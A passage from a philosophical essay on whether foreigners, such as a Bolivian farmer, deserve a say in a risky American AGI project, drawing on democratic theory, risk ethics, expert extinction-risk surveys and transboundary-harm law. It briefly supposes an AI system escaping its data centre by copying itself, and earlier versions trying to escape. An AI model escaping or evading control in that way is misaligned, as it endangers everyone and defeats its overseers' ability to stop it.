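Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, shares Song's concern for equality and solidarity but thinks most writers ask too narrow a question. They ask who may take part in a body's decisions, but we also have to settle where and to whom those decisions apply, and which issues the body may decide. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and few people would call Oxford undemocratic for that. So when a body's decisions affect outsiders, letting them take part is only one remedy. We could also limit where its decisions apply, or take the issue away from it.

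For AGI, limiting where the decision applies would mean keeping the danger inside the United States, which may be impossible if the system escapes. Taking the issue away from Americans is more promising. States could agree that no country may run such a risk on its own authority, and leave Americans in charge of the rest of the project. The farmer would gain protection without joining the American electorate. Miller could support this arrangement, because he accepts that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate without direct democratic control.

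Miller also doubts that taking part in a decision is usually the right way to protect an interest. A selection committee should consider every candidate fairly, but the candidates don't sit on it. Newcomers who get a vote may find that it changes nothing, or that the old majority hardens against them. He concludes that people with interests at stake can generally demand due consideration, sometimes consultation, and only in a narrower range of cases a part in the decision. The committee example, like Nozick's example of the suitors, is less persuasive against the farmer, because she already has a right to what she could lose.

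In earlier work, Miller argued that the right demos depends on which conception of democracy we favour, on a spectrum from liberal to radical. If the main purpose of democracy is to stop rulers from abusing the people in their power, the farmer has a good case for inclusion, because the director's choices may determine whether she lives. If the purpose is for people to reason together to find policies they can all accept, eight billion strangers would make a poor electorate. When a decision could kill everyone, protecting people from those who hold power over them seems the more urgent purpose.

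One part of Miller's argument for a stable demos is weaker for a decision about AGI than it usually is. He measures influence by whether a person can shift the result her way, and in a single vote the losing side usually can't. Equality therefore depends on a long series of votes in which each member can expect to win more often than not. But a vote on AGI could be the last in the series, leaving the losers, whether American or foreign, no later votes in which to make up for the loss.

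Miller also wants the members of a demos to have interlocking interests, so that the same majority doesn't win every time. The people of the world don't meet that condition on trade or religion, but they meet it about as well as Americans do when the issue is avoiding being killed by an AI system.

### A people's right to govern itself

A statist may reply that Americans have a right to run their common affairs, whether or not the arrangement is good for democracy in general. Michael Walzer gave a well-known version of this argument in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), where he defended a country's control over immigration. He thought that without this control there could be no "communities of character", meaning lasting associations whose members have a special commitment to one another.

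Pellegrino (2018), in *The circumstances and context of bounded democracy. Some qualms*, sets out an argument that a democratic people should control who joins it. The argument is that democracies should foster collective self-determination, which requires control over matters of common interest, and that who belongs to the people is one of those matters.

To apply the argument to AGI, we replace immigration with the AGI project. The project is a matter of common interest to Americans, so Americans should control it. But it is also a matter of common interest to Bolivians, who are a people too, with aims of their own that they can't pursue if an American system kills them. So the argument from self-determination gives Bolivia a complaint as well.

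It doesn't give Bolivians a reason to want a world vote, in which they would cast about 0.15 percent of the votes and others could easily outvote them on their own survival. It fits better with a rule that no people may seriously endanger another without its agreement. That rule would give the say to Bolivians as a people, not to the farmer individually.

An example of Pellegrino's suggests that Americans would lose something if a world body took over, even if it decided exactly as they would have done. A scientist called Jack switches on a device that makes a man want an ice cream. The man was going to want one anyway, but Pellegrino thinks he is still unfree, because Jack's will is now among the causes of what he does. (Pellegrino uses the example against the view that democracy has a point only where people disagree.) In the same way, a people could get the policy it wanted without having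 governed itself. But the farmer can make the same complaint about the project, because the director decides for her how much testing to do, even if he happens to do exactly as much as she would have chosen.

### What happens to a citizen's vote

The loss to Americans looks very different for a single citizen than for all citizens together. The table compares a vote among citizens with a world vote and, for simplicity, counts everyone, including children.

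| | Citizens only | Whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 340 million | 8.2 billion |
| One citizen's share of the vote | 1 in 340 million | 1 in 8.2 billion |
| All citizens' share of the vote | 100% | About 4% |
| Chance that one vote decides, if everyone votes by tossing a coin | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 113,000 |

Each citizen's share falls about 24-fold. Song counts this kind of dilution as one reason to reject a world state, and she adds that the inequality in existing large states is no argument for making a demos even larger. But a 24-fold fall can't by itself be the end of self-government. Malta has a little over half a million people, so a Maltese citizen's share is about 600 times an American's, and few people think that Americans have therefore stopped governing themselves. The chance of casting the deciding vote falls only about fivefold. (Real voters don't toss coins, so the odds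 in the table are useful only for comparison.)

The collective loss is much larger. If every American voted one way and outsiders split 53 to 47 the other way, the Americans would lose. If Americans split 60 to 40, a 50.5 to 49.5 split against them among outsiders would overturn their decision.

Whether this is a loss of self-government or a correction depends on what the citizens were entitled to control. When women won the vote, men's share fell from 100 percent to about half, but men had no reason to complain because they had no right to the control over women's lives that they lost. Americans do have a right to decide what the project's engineers earn and how much public money it may spend, so a world vote on those questions would take away some of their self-government. It is much harder to see what would entitle them to decide alone whether Bolivians face a risk of death, so losing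 that power looks more like a correction. The comparison with women is limited, because women lived under all of the country's laws, whereas the farmer is exposed to one danger. It supports giving her a part only in decisions about that danger.

A decision to build would both spend American money and endanger Bolivians. In a world vote, a majority of outsiders could stop Americans from building a dangerous system, which may be fair, but it could also order them to build one because it wanted the cures. An outside check that could only block or delay the project would fit the outsiders' complaint better than an equal vote, and it would leave Americans free to refuse to build.

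### Who decides who belongs

Each of these arguments takes the American people as given. In *On the Demos and Its Kin*, Abizadeh (2012) asks what entitles a democrat to do that. A vote can't settle who the people are, because it would start Goodin's regress. A shared culture, where democrats often look for an answer outside politics, can't settle it either, because politics helps to make a culture and its boundaries. The search for such an answer tends to end in an appeal to common descent. Abizadeh concludes from the all-subjected principle that the demos is "in principle unbounded". He adds that drawing a boundary around the voters is itself a use of power over the people left outside.

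But a boundary, like the resigning monarch's rule, can be justifiable even though nobody voted for it, and Song offers a justification by describing the good it does. Her justification has to fit the question being decided, though. The fact that a boundary makes for fair taxes and decent schools doesn't make it a good boundary for deciding who may endanger whom. Abizadeh's argument is most useful for showing that a statist has to defend the boundary again when the subject changes.

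An unbounded demos doesn't require everyone to vote on everything. Abizadeh earlier allowed that citizens might control their own border alone if cosmopolitan institutions had delegated that control to them and offered everyone reasons for doing so. The world might similarly let Americans run the project on certain conditions. As Song notes, a theory like Abizadeh's does seem to give everyone an equal right to help decide how each person will take part. But the institutions people would need to exercise that right mostly don't exist.

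Suppose a treaty gave a vote to everyone seriously endangered by a decision of the project. The voters on the decision to build are easy to list, but officials would also have to determine which other decisions qualified. Hiring a careless head of security could be as dangerous as training a larger model. If every such decision went to the world, Americans would control almost nothing, and if none did, the project could get around the treaty by dividing a dangerous step into small ones. These officials would hold much of the real power, so we would have to ask who chose them, and the regress that troubled Goodin would start again.

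This is a good reason to keep the list of shared decisions short and to write it down beforehand. A treaty might cover only training runs above a stated size and the release of systems that had failed a particular test. Officials would still face hard cases, but they would have less room to decide who counts.

### Legitimacy that only citizens can judge

In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin (2025) replies to Abizadeh that a democracy can be legitimate without any theory of who ought to belong to it. He follows the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that the first job of politics is to secure order, safety and trust, and that a legitimate state must do this in a way that makes sense to its subjects. Rodin takes these subjects to be the citizens, so on his view foreigners have no part in judging whether a state is legitimate.

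He asks whether a state could take a democratic decision tomorrow without first having to work out who ought to take it. The existing citizens pass this test. An electorate of everyone subject to the state's power fails it, because nobody has a list of its members. This matters a great deal in an emergency. If the system begins copying itself out of a data centre, somebody has to shut it down before foreigners can be consulted. But a decision to build takes months or years, which leaves time to consult them. The test also excludes only electorates whose members haven't been identified. The United Nations General Assembly has a fixed membership and could vote tomorrow, so it would pass.

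Rodin openly accepts that, on his view, Sparta was legitimate for its own citizens even though it enslaved the Helots, whom young Spartans hunted after finishing their military training. Williams also regarded Sparta as legitimate in this sense. On this account, the Spartans dominated the Helots without claiming an authority over them that needed justifying, so the Helots' complaint is about justice, not legitimacy. Williams accepted that nobody could have given the Helots a reason not to revolt.

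This idea of legitimacy helps a statist very little. If a state can be legitimate while its soldiers hunt slaves, then telling the farmer that Americans regard the project as legitimate gives her no reason to put up with it.

Rodin lets the demos grow once including a new group makes sense to the people already in it. Swiss men rejected votes for women by about two to one in a 1959 referendum and accepted them in 1971. It is hard to believe that Swiss women had no claim to the vote until most male voters agreed, even if that is perhaps how the change had to happen.

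### How much control citizens have

The democratic case for excluding foreigners depends on citizens actually holding the project to account. They can do that through elections only if they can find out what officials have done. In November 1944, Americans re-elected Franklin Roosevelt without knowing that their government was building an atomic bomb. Most members of Congress didn't know either, though Congress had funded it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Officials would find it harder to hide an AGI project's data centres, but they could easily classify the test results, which voters would need most.

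Song counts unequal access to knowledge among the main obstacles to political equality, so by her standard this is a serious failure. If only a few dozen people know how the tests went, the accountability she wants the boundary to protect is mostly missing.

Private ownership weakens citizens' control in another way. Voters can't dismiss a chief executive, and under the September accord no public authority receives the companies' audit reports. Shareholders have more formal power than voters, and some are foreign. A Dutch pension fund that owns voting shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, can vote at Alphabet's annual meeting, though shares held mainly by the founders carry ten votes each. Through her pension, the Dutch engineer might have a stronger formal connection to one AI developer than a tenant in Ohio who has no savings.

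These failures remove one objection to giving the farmer a vote, since her vote can't dilute control that citizens don't have. But they don't give her a claim to one. If a bus driver ignores his passengers, the remedy is to make him listen to them. Pedestrians may object if he drives at them, but his failure to listen to his passengers doesn't entitle pedestrians to choose the route.

Weak domestic control does more damage to another defence a statist might offer, that foreigners don't need a say because Americans face the same danger and will restrain the project for everyone's sake. Americans can't do that if they don't know the danger. Even if they do, they may accept a larger risk than foreigners would, because they expect more of the benefits. Suppose the gains from AGI would be worth a 2 percent risk of death to an American but only a 0.5 percent risk to a Bolivian. If the actual risk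 is 1 percent, then even with better accountability at home, perfectly informed American voters would approve a project that perfectly informed Bolivians would refuse.

It would still protect the farmer against a danger so great that Americans would refuse it too. It might also give her information. If officials published the test results for Americans to judge, Bolivians could read them as well. If officials instead briefed a closed committee of Congress, American voters would gain some indirect control, but the farmer would learn nothing.

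### A hearing without a vote

Song wants states to take outsiders into account, and she considers several arrangements that would leave most or all of a country's control with its own citizens. In one, proposed by the political scientist Philippe Schmitter, two states give each other seats in their legislatures, with a right to speak and perhaps to vote on some issues. British members of parliament might sit in the French National Assembly, for example, and French members in the House of Commons. The Dutch engineer's government could plausibly obtain such an exchange, because the project needs Dutch machines. Kenya and Bolivia have much less to offer in return, so the data worker and the farmer would probably get no representation this way.

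David Miller has proposed letting foreign representatives speak, but not vote, in the legislature before it decides. This would burden Americans very little. Congress could hear all 192 other members of the United Nations in 32 hours if each spoke for ten minutes. Song warns that powerful states might treat the speeches as a formality. She thinks the speeches could still have some effect where the majority is uninformed or undecided, as a legislature voting on AGI may well be.

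A forum of ordinary people, drawn by lot from the countries concerned, could also study the question together and recommend a policy. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include about 41 Americans, seven Kenyans, two Dutch people and one or two Bolivians. The farmer would have the same chance of a place as the engineer, whatever her government had to trade. The forum would need access to the test results to do this well, and officials could ignore its recommendation unless a rule required them to reply. Such a rule would give outsiders a right to an answer, while Americans would still cast all the votes.

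## Working out what humane treatment requires when the harm is a risk

Statists grant that the farmer has a right not to be killed, whatever her nationality. The project's director can grant this too and go on building, because he is risking her death rather than killing her. Whether this breaches her right is a question in the ethics of risk imposition, the branch of philosophy about when people may expose others to danger. Until someone answers it, she will know very little about what a promise of humane treatment means for AGI.

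Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that building the more powerful system carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone on earth.

### Counting only the harm that happens

On the simplest view, the director wrongs the farmer only if the system kills her. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tests this view with the case of an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. She leaves it as it is, and it holds. The view implies that she did nothing wrong, which is hard to believe. It also implies that nobody could have told her beforehand whether she was about to do wrong. Goodin rejected the outcome-based reading of "affected" for much the same reason.

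A defender of the simple view might ask whom the engineer harmed. One answer is that a risk is itself a harm. The philosopher John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's way. That person may never step on one, but she has fewer safe routes to choose from. In reply, *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* argues that risks of the kind he describes do not harm anyone. Maheshwari (2021) accepts only a modest version, in which a risk that never materialises harms people through its consequences, such as distress.

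The objection to imposing risks can't rest only on the worry they cause, because then the director could meet it by keeping the project secret from the farmer, and secrecy plainly doesn't help. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The gun doesn't fire, and the friend never finds out, but the man has still wronged him, even if he hasn't harmed him. So the director can't excuse himself by pointing out that nobody has died yet.

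### Setting a limit

Taking a chance with someone's life may wrong her, but a right against every risk she hasn't agreed to would forbid most of ordinary life. Driving to work slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, and so does heating a house with coal. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions, a duty to compensate people and a threshold below which a risk violates no right, and finds serious practical problems with both.

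Nozick had already pointed out that traditional theories of rights set no minimum size of harm, since they hold that stealing even a penny from you violates your rights. It is hard to see why they should set a threshold for the probability of harm either. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that a limit on risk should take account of the benefits. A patient may sensibly accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in an operation that will probably save her life, but nobody should have to accept that chance so that a stranger can have a better phone.

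These objections count against any precise limit, but they don't help the director much. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for fatal risks too small to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and few people propose anything above 1 in 10,000. The project's risk is a hundred times the highest of these figures. Unless the farmer stands to gain something very large, the project is well past the limit, even if we don't know exactly where the limit lies.

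A limit on each person's risk also doesn't account for whether people would die separately or all at once, which matters for AGI. If 8.2 billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million danger, about 8,200 of them will die. If one AI system creates the same danger for all of them at once, almost certainly nobody dies, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone does. A project could also stay within a limit of 1 in 10,000 by dividing its work into a hundred steps that each just met the limit, even though the total risk would be almost one in a hundred.

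Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks the trouble comes from how we understand risk, not rights. Besides asking how probable a harm is, we can ask how abnormal things would have to be for it to happen. If a sober driver with good brakes hits someone, we expect to find some unusual cause. It would be less surprising if an AI system escaped after its builders had watched earlier versions try to escape. By this standard, the director might impose a serious risk on the farmer even if he estimated that the harm was very improbable.

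### Paying people for the danger

Nozick took seriously the idea that people may do risky things if they compensate those they hurt. This would let traffic continue, because drivers could pay for the injuries they caused. He also saw that people would not be compensated for their fear. If anyone could break your arm for a fair price, you would worry about it even if nobody ever broke it.

Since an AGI disaster would leave nobody to compensate, the project would have to pay people beforehand for the risk. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, compensation for a one-in-a-hundred chance of death would be $130,000 per person. Paying that to everyone on earth would cost about $1,070 trillion, around nine times the world's annual output.

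Officials could spend less by scaling the payments to people's incomes. Income per head in Bolivia is about a twentieth of the American figure, so the farmer would get about $6,500 for the same danger. This rule would make poor people the cheapest to endanger. It also wouldn't let her refuse the money. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that people can remain in the power of those who endanger them even after being paid.

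### Counting the expected deaths

Governments often judge dangerous projects by comparing expected harms with expected benefits. The expected number of deaths is the number of people at risk multiplied by the probability that each will die. Suppose that if the more powerful system works, its discoveries will save 5 million American lives and 40 million elsewhere.

| | Citizens | Foreigners | Everyone |
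|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 340 million | 7.86 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Expected deaths (1% chance) | 3.4 million | 78.6 million | 82 million |
| Lives saved if it works | 5 million | 40 million | 45 million |
| Expected lives saved (99% chance) | 4.95 million | 39.6 million | 44.55 million |
| Expected gain or loss of lives | gain of 1.55 million | loss of 39 million | loss of 37.45 million |

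The project passes a test that counts only citizens, because it is expected to save more Americans than it kills, but it fails by a wide margin if the test counts everyone. It fails even if officials treat a foreigner's life as worth only 4 percent of a citizen's.

The two tests give different answers because everyone faces the same danger, but the project would save about 1.5 percent of Americans and only 0.5 percent of foreigners. If the benefits were spread as evenly as the danger, counting only citizens would happen to give the right answer.

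American officials use tests of roughly this kind. Under federal guidance from 2003, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to citizens and residents, and report effects abroad separately. A 2023 revision allowed more consideration of those effects, but in 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version.

A statist can defend some partiality. A government may build hospitals for its own people before it builds any for Bolivians, and nobody calls that inhumane. But failing to save a stranger is different from endangering her, and the statist's own minimum includes a right not to be killed. So a statist can let officials consider only citizens when they hand out benefits, but officials must also count foreigners when they estimate how many people they might kill.

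Counting everyone still isn't enough to respect the farmer's right. Suppose the system would save 90 million Americans and no one else. It now passes a test that counts everyone, with 89.1 million expected lives saved against 82 million expected deaths. Bolivia's 12 million people would bear about 120,000 of those expected deaths and get nothing in return. Hansson objects to cost-benefit tests because they let a large enough gain to some people justify any danger to others. In his example, managers can stop a gas leak by sending in a repairman who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or they can vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and venting the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him.

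The figure of 82 million is also strange because it matches no possible outcome. The system kills either nobody or 8.2 billion people. Averages are a good guide to road safety, where there are thousands of accidents and luck evens out over the years, but Hansson points out that it can't even out for a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. The table also omits people who would otherwise have been born later.

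### What experts estimate

Nobody has measured the chance that AI will kill everyone, so the evidence is opinion. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its fourth survey, from December 2024, it asked them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had been 5 percent a year earlier. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the 25th percentile at 1 percent and the 75th at 25 percent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

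The stipulated 1 percent is therefore near the low end of researchers' estimates. But those estimates covered all future AI rather than one decision by one project, and they included futures in which people survive but have no power.

The survey also has problems. Only about one in ten of the researchers contacted replied, and those at the leading companies are probably underrepresented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) confirms that changes in wording can produce substantially different answers in such surveys. Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential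 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent on a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event, probably in large part because worried people chose to attend.

Some prominent people give figures close to the survey's. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes 20 percent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, but both figures are for a catastrophe, not specifically extinction. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according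 to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Sceptics doubt that such numbers mean much. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can prove or disprove them. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says in the same report that making a deadly virus takes so many exact steps in the right order that an attempt would probably fail.

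Other surveys produce higher or lower numbers, partly because their questions are about smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questioned 272 experts in several rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compared experts with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American national security specialists.

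| Survey | Disaster | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | No date | Median 10% |
| Institute for Security and Technology | At least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of respondents said 5% or more |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk |
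| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |

A headline reporting a 62 percent chance of something terrible could thus refer to an accident with 50 victims. None of these figures shows that the project's risk is 1 percent. But the argument about limits doesn't depend on the surveys being accurate. Suppose the researchers' median is a hundred times too high, and only a tenth of the remaining danger comes from this one decision. The risk from the decision would then be 1 in 10,000, still at the top of the range that people propose for risks too small to matter.

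### A fair exchange of dangers

Hansson wants officials to give each person who faces a danger a justification for it. He presumes that nobody may expose others to risk, then looks for a rule for when to allow exceptions. If a greater benefit to anyone were enough, a factory could sicken its neighbours for the good of the country. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who faces it would again mean banning cars, because a stranger's drive does nothing for you. But if both of you are allowed to drive, you may both be better off.

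The exchange can be less direct. You might live beside a factory that makes my medicine while I live beside one that makes your paint. Hansson also requires fairness, because a system could give most of its benefits to a protected class and leave the workers who face the dangers only slightly better off than if they lived outside society. His final rule is that nobody should face a risk unless it is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that ...".

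Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting people by whether they face the risk, benefit from it or decide about it. American voters do all three, though each has only a tiny part in the decision. The Dutch engineer faces the risk and also benefits through her firm's sales. The Kenyan data worker faces it and gets a wage. The Bolivian farmer only faces it, unless the project's discoveries reach her village. To satisfy Hansson's rule, the project would have to guarantee her a fair share of the gains, such as access to new medicines, or reduce the risk.

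A statist may object that the rule doesn't apply because no social system joins Bolivians and Americans. This would be a good objection to a claim for equal shares of wealth, since on Nagel's view the director has no duties of equality to people with whom he shares no institutions. But Hansson's argument presumes that people may not expose others to risk unless a shared social system permits it, so without such a system the director may not build.

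The comparison with driving also fits AGI poorly. Bolivia gains nothing from permission to build an AGI it can't afford, and everyone would be worse off if many countries used the permission. If ten states each took an independent 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 percent.

The rule's weak point is the word "equitable". Reasonable people would disagree, for example, about how much medicine is a fair return for a one-in-a-hundred chance that they and their children will die. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs further specification.

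### Power over other people's safety

Maheshwari and Nyholm start from a case in Chandler, Arizona, where a self-driving car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy during a trial. His mother complained that the company had never asked whether the family wanted to take part. The boy was unhurt, and she might have made the same complaint even if the cars were fairly safe. On their account, the company dominated the residents, meaning it had unchecked power over the dangers they faced. Power is unchecked to the extent that its holder can use it at will and with impunity. The director has much the same power over the farmer, who can't call on a president or Congress to restrain the director.

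The obvious objection is that this account covers far too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park also exposes strangers to a small danger without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination always counts against an act, but that the benefits outweigh it in trivial cases. This reply is sensible, but it brings back the weighing of risks and benefits and the question of who does it.

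Accountability also doesn't make a danger acceptable. If the director answered to a world assembly and the assembly approved a one-in-two chance of extinction, his power would have a check, but the project would still be monstrous. So a rule against domination can't replace a limit on risk, but it adds a requirement about how people set that limit. Maheshwari and Nyholm propose giving those at risk a role in the decision, so that they can object, make proposals and hold the risk-takers to account. Maheshwari and Nyholm don't say what form the role should take.

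### Whether a right against harm gives a part in deciding

The statist has a good reply, which is that a right against harm doesn't include a right to rule. A Bolivian visiting Ohio has a right that drivers not run her over, but she doesn't help to set the speed limit. The farmer likewise doesn't need a part in the director's decision. If he keeps the danger low enough, he has respected her right and she has nothing further to demand. If the danger is too high, he must stop, even if she had voted for him.

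This reply works well when people broadly agree on how low the risk must be. Speed limits vary only within a fairly narrow range, and the Ohioans who set theirs drive on the same roads as the visitor. There is no such agreement about AGI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The companies continue to develop it. Theories of risk don't settle the matter either, since nobody has derived a threshold or specified a fair exchange.

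Someone therefore has to choose the level, and that choice determines how much the farmer's right protects her. If the director chooses it, he is judging his own case, and her right will protect her only as far as his schedule allows.

The survey of national security specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) shows what such a choice can look like. Respondents said what risk of catastrophe they would accept to continue pursuing American leadership in AI. Of those who also estimated the actual risk, 61 percent put it at or above the level they would accept. These respondents were hardly reckless, then, but they were weighing the danger against American leadership, which is worth much less to a Bolivian.

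A statist could propose leaving the decision to impartial experts. That would be better than leaving it to the director, and experts can estimate the danger better than the farmer can. But they can't determine from test results how much danger a cure is worth. Hansson also observes that for everyone else, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. So the farmer has good reason to want people she trusts to be able to examine the experts' evidence and get an answer when they find a mistake.

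The counter-reply succeeds, but it doesn't justify giving the farmer a vote. It supports her claim to know the danger, to object to the proposed limit and to get a reply. It also supports her claim that the people who set the limit shouldn't answer only to the state that gains from a loose one. A statist can accept all this without making her a co-ruler of the United States. In Rost's summary, the republican philosopher Philip Pettit asks for "equally shared control" where a state coerces its own citizens, and the farmer isn't in that position.

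### Consent and votes

Maheshwari and Nyholm's family in Arizona wanted someone to ask them first. Requiring everyone's consent to AGI in the same way would amount to a ban, because it would give each person a veto. Even if every person on earth had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of them would refuse is more than 99.9 percent.

A vote can produce a decision without unanimity, but it can't replace each person's consent. Someone who consents, like the surgeon's patient, permits what would otherwise violate her own rights. If 60 percent of Bolivians vote to accept the danger, they can't waive the rights of the other 40 percent. So a vote can't make an excessive risk permissible, although it may be a fair way to choose among risks within the limit.

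The difference matters most if every option is dangerous. Suppose a rival will build a worse system unless the United States builds first. A Bolivian might refuse to accept the American project, while a Kenyan might refuse to accept the danger of letting the rival build first. Hansson warns of this kind of stalemate, in which everyone blocks everyone else. If every individual had to consent, the director could neither build nor hold back. A vote would at least settle which he should do, and those who lost could still demand that he make the danger as small as he can.

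## Choosing between notice, consultation and consent: what law and treaties provide

Factories, dams and reactors have long endangered people in neighbouring countries, and governments have developed rules for dealing with this. The rules entitle outsiders to warnings, consultation and sometimes answers, but hardly ever to a veto. Most of these rights belong to governments, so the Bolivian farmer benefits only if her government uses them.

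### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter in Trail, Canada, a few miles north of the American border, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The farmers there had no vote in Canada, but the US government took up their complaint and the two countries agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Lawyers usually trace the no-harm rule, that a state must not let activities on its territory seriously harm other states, to this decision.

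Canada paid for the damage, and the smelter had to limit and monitor its smoke. It could stay open, and the Americans got no say in running it. This outcome is close to Goodin's fallback of compensation without a vote.

The tribunal's rule covered only injuries established by "clear and convincing evidence". The Washington farmers could point to their ruined crops, but the Bolivian farmer would have no such evidence until the system escaped, and by then it might have killed her. The rule could help her only if it applied to the risk of injury.

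### The 2001 articles

The International Law Commission (2001), a group of lawyers who draft rules for the United Nations General Assembly, wrote articles on hazardous activities that extend the no-harm rule to risks of harm. The articles cover activities likely to cause significant harm abroad and those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone would easily qualify. Officials can't escape the duty by failing to assess the risk, because the test is what a properly informed observer would have known. The articles also cover the activities of private companies, which the state must regulate.

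The table matches the main steps with the forms a say can take.

| Step | What the state must do | Form of say for other states |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Study the possible harm abroad before authorising the activity | None yet |
| Notification | Send the assessment and the data behind it, then wait up to six months for a response | Information |
| Consultation | Look in good faith for safety measures that both sides accept | Consultation |
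| Request from a state that received no notice | Notify it, or explain in writing why no notice is due | An answer |
| Decision | Take the other states' interests into account | No vote or veto |

Under these rules, the United States would have to send Bolivia its assessment of the AGI project and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to build. A director who thinks a rival is three months behind would find that very hard to accept. If no notice arrived, Bolivia could request one and give its reasons. If it then found the American reply unsatisfactory, it could demand consultations and ask for a pause while they lasted. The United States would have to suspend the work for a reasonable period "where appropriate", and the two states could disagree about when that is.

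States must also inform the people an activity is likely to affect, including people abroad like the farmer, and find out what they think. She could use American courts on the same terms as an American, though that wouldn't help her much if Americans couldn't sue a secret project.

If consultations fail, the state may go ahead. The Commission wanted consultations to be more than a formality, but without giving other states a veto. It cites a 1957 arbitration over Lake Lanoux, where Spain objected to a French hydroelectric scheme on a river that flowed into Spain. The tribunal said that consultations must be genuine, but it also recognised that a state could paralyse them in bad faith. That risk is a good reason not to require a neighbour's permission for a dam, since the neighbour could demand a lot in return. It is a weaker reason when the activity could kill everyone in the objecting state,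 but the articles make no exception for this.

They also set no maximum risk. A state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm, or at least make it as unlikely as possible, but it doesn't have to guarantee success. If the risk were still one in a hundred after the project's officials had done their best, the articles wouldn't clearly forbid the project. The governments would weigh its benefits to the United States against the possible harm to Bolivia, along with the cost of prevention and other factors. Hansson's objection to cost-benefit tests applies here too.

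The duty of care is still fairly demanding. The Commission cites the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the United States accused Britain of letting Confederate warships leave British ports. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued for care in proportion to what was at stake, and the tribunal seemed to prefer that standard. Under it, taking as much care to protect Bolivians as Ohioans would not be enough to defend the project.

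Secrecy could take away much of this protection. A state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, so long as it provides as much information as it can. That would include a general description of the danger and of how much harm it could do. Bolivia might therefore be told that the system could kill everyone, but not be given the information its scientists would need to check how likely that is.

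The articles are also not a treaty. The General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and in 2015 the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them. Some of their contents still bind states as customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding. In 2010, for example, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a state must assess an industrial project that might do significant environmental harm across a border.

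The same case suggests that a right to notice gives little protection when a state ignores it. Uruguay had approved pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina without giving the notice that a treaty between them required. The court declared that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and negotiate, but found no proof that the mill in operation had illegally polluted the river. The mill kept running, and the declaration was Argentina's only remedy.

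### Harm through software

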